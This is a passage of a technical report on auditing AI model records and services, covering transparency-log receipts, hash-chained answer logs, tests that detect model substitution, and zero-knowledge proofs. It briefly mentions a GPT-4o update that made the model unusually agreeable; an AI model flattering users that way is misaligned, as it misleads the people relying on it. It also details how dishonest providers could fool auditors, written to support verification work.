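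*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), the companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines what a receipt contains. The log is a Merkle tree with one leaf per statement. A receipt contains the number of entries in the log, the statement's position, the digests needed to get from that entry to the root, and the operator's signature on the root. In one example, the log has 20 entries and the receipt for position 17 includes three digests. To check a receipt, the auditor hashes the statement together with the digests to obtain a root, then verifies the operator's signature on that root. The receipt should omit the root so that the auditor's software has to compute it and cannot mistakenly verify a signature on a root unrelated to the statement.

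Another kind of receipt, a consistency receipt, shows that a log begins with the same entries that an earlier receipt covered, such as the first 20 entries of a log that now has 104. The operator could not produce this receipt if it had deleted or reordered any of those 20.

The provider should store the receipt with the record so that the auditor can check both without contacting the operator. The receipt is also useful after a certificate expires, when the signature may stop verifying even though the record has not changed. It shows that the operator checked the signature at registration, and the operator can issue a fresh receipt for an old entry. It is prudent to register a file with two or more logs, which the architecture permits, if the AI Act requires the provider to keep it for ten years, because one operator may close in that time.

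Receipts can reveal more than the provider intends, because they include the size of the log. In an example from Steele and colleagues, a log holds only breach notices, so each receipt shows how many breaches came before.

If M's provider later discovers that it miscounted the compute, it can't edit the entry, so it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. An auditor who looks up all statements about M will then find both figures and the date of the correction.

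### Logging individual answers

A provider that answers a million questions a day could register each one, but a hash-chained log is cheaper. The provider writes an entry e for each answer, with the time, M's weights digest, the random seed, and salted digests of the question, the provider's added instructions and the answer. It then computes a running digest:

h_n = H(h_{n−1} ‖ H(e_n))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means concatenation, and h_{n−1} is the running digest after the previous entry. If the provider changes entry 500, h_500 and every later digest change.

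The chain alone does not stop the provider from changing a record and recomputing all the later values. To prevent this, the provider has to register the latest running digest in an outside log at regular intervals. With hourly registration, the provider of M would make 24 log entries a day, each covering about 42,000 answers. It could rewrite the most recent hour without detection, but nothing older. A shorter interval reduces the period open to rewriting but requires more registrations.

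To check one answer against the hourly digest, an auditor needs the entry itself, the running digest before it, and the digest of every later entry in that hour, which can be tens of thousands of values. If the provider also builds a Merkle tree over the hour's entries and registers its root, the auditor needs only 16 digests (512 bytes) besides the entry. The chain still shows the order of the answers. Neither structure discloses other customers' questions, because the auditor sees only their digests.

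Salts are necessary here too. A system that approves or denies insurance claims has only two possible answers, so without a salt anyone could hash both and see which one matches the digest. When a customer asks for the deletion of personal data, the provider can delete the text and the salt but keep the digest, so the chain can still be verified. Whether the remaining digest counts as personal data depends on data-protection law.

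The chain preserves whatever the provider wrote, even if it is false, and does not reveal answers the provider left out. Customers can catch some of these problems if the provider sends them a signed copy of each entry, and its salt, with the answer. A customer whose signed entry is missing from the log has evidence against the provider.

No internet standard defines the fields of such an entry, or of M's record. RFC 9943 treats the payload as opaque, and its examples come from ordinary software. Individuals have submitted Internet-Drafts that would define formats for AI systems, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. These drafts are only proposals, even if they look like standards. A provider that adopts one should archive the exact version and register its digest next to the records, because an auditor may need the definitions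 long after the draft has expired.

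## Checking a committed record and seeing its limits

An auditor who asks for M's record a year after release should receive the record itself, the provider's signature and the log's receipt. The check has six steps.

1. Recompute the canonical form and the digest.
2. Check the signature and find out whose key made it.
3. Check the receipt.
4. Compare the dates in the record and the log with the event in question.
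5. Look for missing and competing records.
6. Compare the contents with evidence from outside the record.

Software does the first three steps in seconds. A carefully made false record can pass the first five.

### Recomputing the digest

The auditor's software reads the record, puts it in canonical form, hashes it and compares the result with the logged digest. A match rules out changes to the hashed bytes since the digest was logged, but the auditor may see something different on screen.

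Suppose the provider logs a record with the true compute figure, 3×10^25, then sends the auditor a file that lists the field twice, first as 8×10^24 and then as 3×10^25. The canonicalization rules forbid duplicate fields, but a tool built on an ordinary JSON parser may silently drop the first value and compute a digest that matches the log. If the auditor's document viewer keeps the first value instead, the auditor sees 8×10^24 alongside a successful check. The auditor can prevent this by reading the figures from the canonical bytes that the tool hashed, or by using a parser that rejects duplicates.

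Differences between parsers also cause false alarms. Some programming languages store large whole numbers exactly, but the canonicalization scheme rounds them. If a record stores a long random seed as a number, a homemade tool written in such a language may hash every digit, while a conforming tool hashes the rounded value. The digests then differ for the same file, so an auditor who sees a mismatch should try a second tool before suspecting the provider.

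A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, since a changed accent alters the digest as completely as a changed compute figure. The auditor can test harmless explanations one by one, such as encoding an accented letter differently, restoring the quotation marks around a number, or adding an omitted salt. If one version matches, it must be the original, because nobody can construct a different record with the same digest. If none matches, the auditor should ask for the exact bytes the provider signed. A provider that cannot produce them has lost or changed its record, and the auditor cannot tell which.

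### The signature and the receipt

The auditor can learn from a contract or a legal filing which identity to expect in the signature. Birkholz and colleagues allow several issuers to make conflicting statements about the same product, and leave the reader to decide which to trust. A reseller could therefore sign a record that gives M a higher accuracy, and a log that accepts any valid signature would issue a receipt for it. The auditor should also ask whether anyone has reported the key stolen, because the standard does not specify how to revoke a key.

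To check the receipt, the auditor needs the log operator's public key and a reason to trust that operator. The standard lets a reader check only the receipt and rely on the operator to have checked the provider's signature, so a tool that reports only "valid" may not have checked that signature itself. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that software could report separately on the signature, the validity period and the proof of inclusion, and an auditor should prefer tools that do so.

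A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the regulator 8×10^24 at position 17 and a customer 3×10^25 at the same position. The standard calls this equivocation. Both receipts would pass because the operator would sign both roots. An auditor working alone cannot detect this, so auditors should exchange receipts. If two receipts lead to different roots for a log of the same size, the operator's signatures on those roots prove the fraud.

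The provider can also show different records to different parties without the log operator's help. It could register one record in a log that the regulator watches and another in a log that customers use, or give customers a signed record that it never registered. To guard against unregistered records, Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject a signed statement if they can find no receipt for it from a log they trust. To detect different records registered in separate logs, the auditor has to ask which logs the provider uses and search all of them.

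### Dates and missing records

The log shows that the record existed by the date it was added, but not when it was written. Suppose M's record is dated 3 February, a customer complains about M in September, and the log added the record on 5 October. The record may still be accurate, but the provider could have written it with the complaint in mind. The auditor should go by the time when the log added the entry rather than the date on the receipt, since an operator can issue a new receipt for an old entry. The auditor can check that time against the entries on either side. The order of entries does not show the order of signing, because a provider can sign a record and register it later.

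Providers can also choose which records to register. Suppose M picks words partly at random, so its accuracy varies from run to run, with an average of 0.900 and a standard deviation of 0.010. A single run then reaches 0.912 about 12 per cent of the time. If the provider runs the test 20 times, the chance that at least one run reaches 0.912 is about 91 per cent. The provider can register that run and leave out the other 19, and every check will pass because the registered figure is a real result.

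The log does not reveal the 19 omitted runs. They would be detectable if the provider had to register its plan beforehand, including the number of runs and the digest of the test file, or if the auditor could compare the log with bills for computing time. A proof of computation for the best run would not help, because that run did take place.

The auditor should search for competing records even when a record passes every check, because the record and its receipt remain valid after the provider registers a correction. A search by issuer and subject finds corrections, but the provider chooses the subject's name, so this search would miss a less flattering record filed under "M-preview". A search for everything the provider has signed would find it.

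### Testing the contents

Reviewing documentation takes time even when nobody doubts its accuracy. The impact assessment for the EU's AI Act estimated that reviewing the documents for an AI system that serves as a safety component in a product would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) cites that estimate and proposes replacing much of the work with machine-readable records. Each supplier of a model or dataset fills in its own card, and a program applies the Act's rules to the whole set. The program relies on the values suppliers enter, so a false figure of 8×10^24 would make it apply the wrong rules. Someone still has to check the values against another source.

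The weights digest is the easiest field to compare, because the auditor can hash a weights file directly. The digest also changes when somebody saves the same weights in another format, so a mismatch does not prove that the provider swapped the model. If the provider still has the original file, the auditor can load both files and compare the values one by one. If all the values are equal, the two files hold the same model.

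Quantization changes the values of a model's weights. If the provider documents its method, the auditor can often quantize the original weights the same way and check whether the result has the same digest as the copy. The scores in the record may not apply to the copy, however. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their 8-bit versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent. On a mathematics test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.4 per cent and its 8-bit version 15.2 per cent. A quantized version therefore needs its own scores in the record.

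Even a correct digest does not show which model answers customers' questions, because M's six fields describe only a weights file. A provider could publish an accurate record of M, send most questions to a cheaper model, and pass every check described so far.

### Model names and what runs behind them

Customers usually connect a record to a service by the model's name, but the name can stay the same when the model changes. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name did not change, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

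Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how stable such names are. Between March and May 2026 they sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names, and recorded a code in each response that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration. Four of the names included a date, which developers take to mean a frozen version. Each of these four returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of a name's responses. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and a change of hardware or serving software could alter it while the weights stayed the same, so these results are not evidence that OpenAI swapped models. But they do mean that an outsider cannot use the name or the code to confirm that the system is still the one that somebody audited.

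### Statistical tests of commercial endpoints

Without the provider's help, an auditor can still compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. In their basic test, the auditor sends 25 prompts to the service ten times each, and does the same with the reference copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the texts agree, and then computes:

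distance = (average agreement within the service's answers) + (average agreement within the reference answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the distance is close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes the distance each time. If fewer than, say, 1 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

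Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested, only two had disclosed a modification that could alter the output. Ten of the 11 endpoints (each one model at one company's address) that were found to differ belonged to the other seven. The companies may have had harmless reasons, but their documentation was incomplete. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the two companies that had disclosed a change, and all its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues declare the connection and state that they did not share results with any provider before publication.

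Two later audits tested resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer does not. They sent a fixed set of questions and matched the answers against a database of known models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how often a reseller's answers differed from the official model's on obscure factual questions that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong.

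| Audit | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Four Llama models at nine companies, summer 2024 | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models at three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 |
| Fang and colleagues | Resold models on six platforms | 7 of 28 |

None of these is a random sample, so the table does not show how common substitution is across the market. Zhang and colleagues chose popular resellers and do not extend their findings to the other 14 services they identified. Their method's error rates are low enough to take the result seriously. On endpoints they built, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutes 5 per cent of the time. At the 3 per cent rate, testing 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

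Some of the 11 failures are still odd. For example, one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which would normally cost more to provide. Passing did not guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37 per cent through the resellers and 84 per cent through Google's own service. The study could not establish why.

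### What the tests miss and what they wrongly flag

A provider that replaces only some answers is much harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' writing apart were right only about half the time. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

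Cai and colleagues ran two models locally with all randomness switched off, sent the same 100 prompts to several commercial services, and never got an exact match. Differences in hardware and software probably changed some words. An auditor who reruns a disputed answer with the logged seed should therefore not treat different wording as evidence of a model swap.

Honest changes of settings cause the opposite error, a false alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a service by asking its model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to make different choices. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of four models. But when the researchers kept DeepSeek Flash and added an instruction, such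 as a request for lower-case answers, the test flagged it at least 99 per cent of the time. The test can show that a service behaves differently from the reference, but not whether the model or the instructions changed.

The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time. It flagged the same model only 8 per cent of the time when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had changed slightly, but 61 per cent of the time when only the amount of reasoning before each answer had changed.

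If M's committed record also included the provider's added instructions and default settings, the auditor could apply them to the reference copy, and any remaining difference would be harder to explain away.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead corrects for unknown settings. It requires the claimed model's weights. The auditor uses them to compute how improbable each answer is, compared with what the model would typically write:

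z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the t-th word or word fragment, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of s_t under the model at that point. A provider's settings shift z for all answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers with a very high z. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero, then counts the answers whose z still exceeds 3.

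*API-TAIL* tested this on 26 honest endpoints and wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues caught none once its threshold allowed for the same range of honest settings. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the model's own developer. Even when that release answered a quarter of the requests, the method caught it only 7 per cent of the time.

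Customers cannot use this test on M because its weights are secret. The Commission could, if it obtained the weights under its evaluation powers. Customers can use the methods that need only a trusted endpoint, but the only such endpoint for M may be the provider's own. They could then learn whether a reseller differs from the provider, but nothing about the provider itself. Ristea and Mavroudis add that no test based on questions can catch a provider that has tuned its system to pass it. Stronger evidence about individual answers requires proofs of inference or hardware attestation.

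### What a false record is worth to an enforcer

Birkholz and colleagues write that the transparency provided by logs "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". They leave the consequences, such as fines, to applicable law.

This accountability matters if investigators find that M's compute figure is false. Without a signed and logged record, the provider could replace the document, call the old one a draft, or dispute the date. With one, it would have to argue that somebody stole its key. If the Commission formally asks for the compute figure, the provider must either repeat the false number and risk a fine for a misleading answer, or contradict its own signed statement. An honest provider benefits too, because nobody without its key can attribute a false record to it.

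Precise statements are more useful to an enforcer. A statement such as "8×10^24 operations, counted by this rule" can turn out to be false, but it is hard to prove that a provider did not "source its data responsibly". A regulator that wants enforceable records should therefore specify the fields and counting rules itself.

The enforcer also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as electricity bills, chip purchases or an employee's testimony. Without such evidence, a false record does the provider no harm and may even help it by looking official.

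An enforcer also has to be able to reach the signer. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written. An enforcer with signed records from such sellers would have nobody to fine.

Finally, the false statement has to be about the matter in dispute. Serving a cheaper model in place of M does not contradict M's six-field record, but it would contradict a log that records M's weights digest with each answer. A statistical test could not show which log entries were false, because it evaluates a batch of answers and can be wrong for the reasons above. It could still justify an inspection, and if the inspectors found the cheaper model, the signed entries would show when the provider had claimed to be using M.

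## Proving facts about a committed record without disclosing it

M's provider may want to show a customer that training compute was below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without revealing the exact figure, which would help competitors estimate what the model cost. The provider can do this with a zero-knowledge proof about the committed record. The proof covers only what the provider wrote in the record, so it doesn't verify that the recorded figure is correct. It is easy to confuse with a proof of computation because it uses the same cryptography and the claim is about training compute.

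### The relation

The public values are the threshold and the commitment c, which the provider signed and logged on release day. The private values are the record m and the random number r. The relation is:

c = Commit(canon(m); r) and m.training_compute < 10^25

Here canon(m) is the canonical form of the record m. In words, the provider knows a record and a random number such that c commits to the record's canonical form, and the record's compute field is below 10^25. The verifier should take c from the log, because otherwise the provider could write a new record for each customer.

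Neither condition refers to a training run or a weights file, so a provider with a false record could produce this proof as easily as an honest provider could.

### Proving something about one field

The provider could compute c from the whole record at once, but a Merkle tree over the fields makes it easier to prove something about one of them. M's record has six fields, and two empty ones bring the total to eight, so the tree has three levels. In alphabetical order, training compute is the fifth field. The provider hashes the field's name, its value x and a salt r_5 to get a leaf, then reaches the root in three steps:

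leaf = H("training_compute" ‖ x ‖ r_5)

a = H(leaf ‖ s_1)

b = H(a ‖ s_2)

c = H(s_3 ‖ b)

The field's membership path consists of the digests s_1, s_2, and s_3, where s_1 is the leaf for the weights digest, s_2 covers the two empty fields, and s_3 covers the first four fields.

A provider willing to disclose the compute figure x doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. It gives the customer x, the salt and the path, and the customer recomputes the root. The salt and path add 128 bytes to the figure. The other fields stay hidden as long as every leaf has its own salt.

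To hide the figure too, the provider keeps x, the salt and the path private. It proves that they satisfy the four equations and that x is below 10^25. Proving the second claim is awkward because proof systems calculate modulo a very large prime, often about 2^254. Negative numbers wrap round to huge positive ones, so "less than" has no direct meaning.

A range check avoids this problem. The provider computes d = 10^25 − 1 − x and proves that x and d each fit in 84 binary digits. To do this, it proves that every digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits represent the right number. For M, d is 2×10^24 − 1, which fits. If x were 3×10^25, d would be negative and would wrap round to a number about 254 binary digits long, which doesn't fit.

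Each range check reveals a little about the figure. A customer who already knew it was between 10^24 and 10^25 could determine it to two significant digits with seven well-chosen thresholds. The provider should therefore prove only comparisons with thresholds set by a law or a contract.

### Fixing the layout first

Nobody can write the proof until the byte layout of the record is fixed. If the provider had hashed the record as ordinary JSON text, with a salt as a seventh field, the proof would have to locate the compute figure somewhere in 354 bytes. A JSON parser tracks quotation marks, backslashes and nested records, and its next step can change at every character. Most proof systems fix the whole calculation in advance, so the prover must do the work for every possible step at every position.

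Searching for the text "training_compute" would take less computation but would be unsafe. The record might contain a nested description of an earlier, smaller model with its own compute field, or it might list the field twice. A dishonest provider could then use the lower figure in the proof.

Using the canonical form of RFC 8785 with a fixed list of fields solves this problem. The weights digest always comes last and always has the same length, so exactly 86 characters follow the compute figure. The proof can check that the values contain no quotation marks and that all other bytes match a template, which rules out duplicate and nested fields.

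A tree avoids parsing, but if a provider signs the JSON document and publishes the tree separately, the two may not match. The document could give 3×10^25 while the tree contains 8×10^24, and every proof against the tree would still pass. Proving that they match would require parsing the JSON after all. It is simpler to sign the tree's root and treat the JSON text only as a readable copy. An inspector who obtains the fields and salts can then rebuild the tree and compare its root with the logged one.

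### How large the proof is

Engineers measure the size of a relation in constraints, each roughly one multiplication that the proof has to check. SHA-256 needs about 27,000 constraints per 64-byte block. Hashing the leaf takes two blocks, and so does each of the three steps to the root, for a total of about 216,000 constraints. The range check and the conversion of the decimal digits add a few hundred.

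With Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, the total would be around 2,000. However, Poseidon is not NIST-approved, and few ordinary signing and logging tools support it.

The tree doesn't reduce the hashing for a record as short as M's, whose 354-byte text fits in six blocks, but it does for long documents. Hashing 200 kilobytes of technical documentation would take more than 80 million constraints, compared with about 600,000 for one field in a tree of 1,024 fields.

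A forward pass, the calculation by which a model produces one token (a word or part of a word), takes about 8 billion multiplications in a model with 8 billion parameters, some 37,000 times the size of the record relation. The gap in proving time is smaller, because special techniques check large matrix multiplications in bulk. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token on one processor core for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At that speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than eight hours to prove, whereas a laptop can prove the record relation in seconds. With Groth16, a widely used proof system, the record proof is less than 200 bytes.

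Auditors can use this difference. If a provider produces a "proof of training compute" for a large model within seconds, it has almost certainly proved something about a record rather than about the training itself.

### ZKPROV and the hospital's signature

Some published systems also prove less about training than their descriptions suggest. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) set out to show that a model learned from an approved dataset, such as a hospital's patient records, while avoiding the heavy computation needed to prove the training itself.

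The hospital signs a description of each dataset. The description contains the root of a tree over the data, attributes such as "cancer" or "age_65+", and administrative identifiers. The company that runs the model receives the data, the description and the signature, and fine-tunes a base model. It then subtracts the old weights from the new ones and commits to the differences. For each layer j of the model, it also computes a binding value:

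B_j = Σ_k ΔW_j[k] · v_j[k]

Here ΔW_j[k] is the change in the k-th weight of the layer, and v_j is a list of pseudorandom numbers. Namazi and colleagues intend the binding values to tie the model to the dataset. With each answer, the company sends a proof of four statements:

1. The hospital's signature on the committed description is valid.
2. The company computed each binding value correctly from the committed differences.
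3. The differences equal the new weights minus the base weights.
4. A published hash combines the commitment to the description with this question and this answer.

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air.

| Layers | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.84 s | 0.43 s |
| 16 | 1.13 s | 0.73 s |
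| 32 | 1.45 s | 1.06 s |

These times are hard to rely on. Namazi and colleagues report the same three pairs of times for one, two and three datasets with eight layers, and they give a proving time of 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. They also report about 10,000 constraints for one dataset, although the eight layers hold 800,000 parameters. This kind of proof system needs a separate constraint for each product of two private numbers, so binding values over all the parameters would need at least 800,000 constraints. The benchmark probably covered less than the full relation.

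None of the four statements concerns a training step. If the company fine-tuned the model on scraped web forums and never opened the hospital's files, all four checks would still pass, because the signature would be valid and the company could compute correct differences and binding values from the forum-trained weights. The binding values don't prevent this, because the company derives the pseudorandom numbers from random values it chose itself, and no check compares the result with anything computed from the patient records. The fourth statement involves only hashing the text, so it doesn't show that the model wrote the answer either.

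Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies that the dataset influenced the model. Under their narrower formal definition of soundness, a proof is forged only if it contains a signature on a description that the hospital never signed. The proof therefore establishes that the company holds a genuine signed description, not that the dataset influenced the model. They propose combining their system with separate proofs of training and inference, which could support the broader claim if all the proofs referred to the same dataset root and weights.

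### Adding membership proofs to proofs of training

A proof that training took place doesn't show where the data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies properties of trained models, assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and excludes attacks in which the provider forges it. According to the paper, earlier research on proofs of training makes the same assumption. A signed description like the hospital's, or a proof about which records the dataset contains, could justify this assumption.

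*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor might break data-protection law, so the bank instead commits to them on a public ledger before the training. The company commits to its training data and proves each training step. The bank then proves whether each row of the company's data belongs to the bank's set.

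The bank must be able to prove whether a row is present or absent, so Sharma uses a construction by the cryptographers Micali, Rabin and Kilian instead of a simple Merkle tree. A hash of each row determines its place in a tree with 128 levels, and the bank shows that a row is absent by proving that its place is empty. A membership proof is about 20 kilobytes however large the set is, and an auditor can check one in milliseconds.

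The training proofs cover linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than language models. With 256 rows of 23 values each, one training step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check. Sharma estimates about six minutes per step for 30,000 rows, or ten hours for 100 steps. In a test on 4,096 rows, the auditor correctly identified every row that came from the bank. The test included no forged proofs, so it doesn't show whether they would fail.

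Sharma's protocol has a gap similar to the one between a document and a separate tree. The training proof uses commitments to the columns of the data table, while the membership check uses commitments to the rows, and the protocol doesn't ensure that both cover the same data. The company could train on the stolen records and submit other rows for the membership check. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

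The company could also alter each stolen record slightly, for example by adding one dollar to a credit limit. The altered row would have a different commitment and count as absent. Random salts would protect the rows from guessing, but they are hard to add because the bank and the company must compute the same commitment for the same row.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, instead build conditions on the record into the training proof. The provider commits to a manifest of data sources, licences and quotas, and the proof shows that the training kept to the quotas. For a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, they report 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step and less than 200 milliseconds to check the final proof. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore take roughly five to nine hours to prove. The quotas depend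 on accurate labels, so a pirated book that the manifest lists under an open licence would count as licensed data.

In ZkAudit, a system that Allen and colleagues describe, the provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that dataset. An auditor can then choose any function of the committed data and ask for its result, such as the number of documents from a particular publisher.

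### When the declared number is enough

A verifier who accepts the proof about M's record learns that the declared number satisfies the rule. If the provider measured its own compute, the proof adds no evidence that the number is true. The proof can also make a false number harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare a hidden number with their own estimates of the provider's chip or electricity use.

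The proof is enough when the question is about the declaration itself. For example, the provider could prove to regulators in Tokyo and Brussels that the commitments it gave them contain the same compute figure.

Such a proof can also be enough when an independent party measured the number and signed the record. Suppose M's provider trained on rented chips, and the cloud company metered the run and signed a record of 8×10^24 operations. The relation must then also require that the signature on the record is valid under the cloud company's public key. The Tokyo regulator could rely on the cloud company's measurement without seeing the figure. Likewise, if an outside laboratory measured M's accuracy and signed the result, the provider could prove to a customer that the accuracy exceeds the 0.90 in their contract.

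The regulator would still have to ask whether the cloud company had a reason to please a large customer, and whether it metered the whole run, because the provider could have trained part of M on another company's chips.

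## Proving that a stated model produced an answer

To show that M produced a particular answer, the provider needs a proof of inference, which covers the calculation itself and not just M's record. For a question x and an answer y, the relation is:

c_W = Commit(W; ρ) and F(W, x) = y

Here c_W is the commitment to the weights, and only the weights W and the random number ρ are private. F is the full calculation that turns a question into an answer, including any instructions the provider adds and the rule for choosing each token.

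Each forward pass, which produces one token, alternates between multiplying by large matrices of weights and applying non-linear functions, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The proof of a forward pass has six steps.

1. Rewrite the model as whole-number arithmetic.
2. Commit to the weights and the intermediate values.
3. Prove the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol.
4. Prove the non-linear functions with lookup tables.
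5. Open the commitments at the points that the sumcheck and lookup steps need.
6. Send the proof to the verifier, who checks it against c_W, x and y.

### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, known as a finite field. Models normally use floating-point numbers, so the provider has to build an integer version of M by multiplying each value by a scale and rounding the result. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.273 becomes 27 and an input of 1.52 becomes 152. Their product is 4,104, which stands for 0.4104 because the two scales multiply to 10,000. The model then divides by 100 and rounds to 41, which stands for 0.41, while the exact product is 0.41496.

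The relation must specify every rounding like this one. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could pick whichever rounding led to the answer it wanted. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving computations by models with public weights, defines the integer model bit for bit, including how each token is chosen.

The size of the prime affects how much computation a proof takes. zkLLM and zkGPT, two early provers for language models, use primes of about 255 bits. Any value in the model fits into one number of that size, but each multiplication takes many processor instructions. FlashProve, a prover that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, uses a 64-bit prime, and Sable uses the 31-bit prime 2,130,706,433.

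With a small prime, values can wrap round. Modulo 17, for example, 20 equals 3, so a prover whose calculation gave 3 could continue with 20 instead and still satisfy the equation. This can easily happen in a real model. Solberg calculates that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, a quarter of Sable's prime. The proof therefore needs range checks, like the one on the compute figure in M's record, to show that no value has exceeded p.

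### Committing to weights and intermediate values

The provider commits to M's weights once. For every answer it also commits to the intermediate values, such as the output of each layer, so that it cannot adjust them after learning which ones the verifier will test. These values outnumber the weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable commits to about 6×10^11 numbers. They don't fit in a graphics processor's (GPU's) memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time.

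With a plain Merkle tree, a prover who falsified one number in 600 billion would almost certainly go undetected, because the verifier can inspect only a few positions. Sable and FlashProve first encode the data with a Reed–Solomon code, the kind of error-correcting code that lets scratched compact discs play. Sable's code doubles the data's length and makes the encodings of any two different inputs differ in more than half of their positions. Random sampling can detect a difference that large, and Sable's verifier makes 153 random queries.

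The commitment from this process is different from the SHA-256 digest in M's record. The provider could in principle prove that W has that digest, but hashing a 400-gigabyte weights file inside a proof would take about 1.7×10^14 constraints (27,000 per 64 bytes), more than 800 times the number of multiplications in one forward pass of a model that size. M's record should therefore list the proof system's commitment next to the SHA-256 digest, and an auditor needs a reason to believe that both belong to the same weights. With Sable, anyone who has the weights can recompute the commitment.

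### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Suppose one step of the model multiplies A = [[1,2],[3,4]] by B = [[5,6],[7,8]], and the prover gives the result as C = [[19,22],[43,50]]. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but there is a cheaper test. It picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10), and computes both sides of C·r = A·(B·r):

C·r = (19 + 220, 43 + 500) = (239, 543)

B·r = (5 + 60, 7 + 80) = (65, 87)

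A·(65, 87) = (65 + 174, 195 + 348) = (239, 543)

The results match. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, C·r would be (249, 543) and the test would fail.

The prover must fix C before the verifier picks r. A prover that already knew r could replace the first row of C with (29, 21), which also gives 29 + 210 = 239. If C is fixed first, a wrong C passes for at most one in p of the possible vectors r.

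The test saves nothing for matrices this small, but for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, while multiplying them takes about 69 billion.

This test is called Freivalds' algorithm, and customers can run a version of it themselves if the model's weights are public. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a server runs the model and sends the customer's computer the result of every matrix multiplication. The customer's computer checks the results and does the non-linear steps itself. In these systems each matrix usually multiplies a single vector, in which case the plain test takes as much computation as the multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues therefore prepare an encoded copy of each matrix in advance, so that the test takes little computation.

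A laptop without a separate graphics card received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run. The server produces no proof and does almost no extra work. The method would suit customers of the companies that host Meta's downloadable models, and some of those companies failed the statistical tests described earlier. It does not suit M, because the customer would need the weights.

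### What sumcheck adds

If M's weights are secret, the verifier cannot compute A·(B·r). The sumcheck protocol reduces the matrix product to a claim about one value from each matrix, and the prover can then show those values from its commitments.

Continuing the example, the verifier picks another random vector, q = (1, 2), to combine the rows. The left side becomes one number, 1 × 239 + 2 × 543 = 1,325. On the right side, q·A is (7, 10) and B·r is still (65, 87), so the claim is:

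7 × 65 + 10 × 87 = 1,325

The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line a(t) = 7 + 3t equals 7 at t = 0 and 10 at t = 1, and b(t) = 65 + 22t does the same for 65 and 87. The prover sends their product:

g(t) = a(t) × b(t) = 455 + 349t + 66t²

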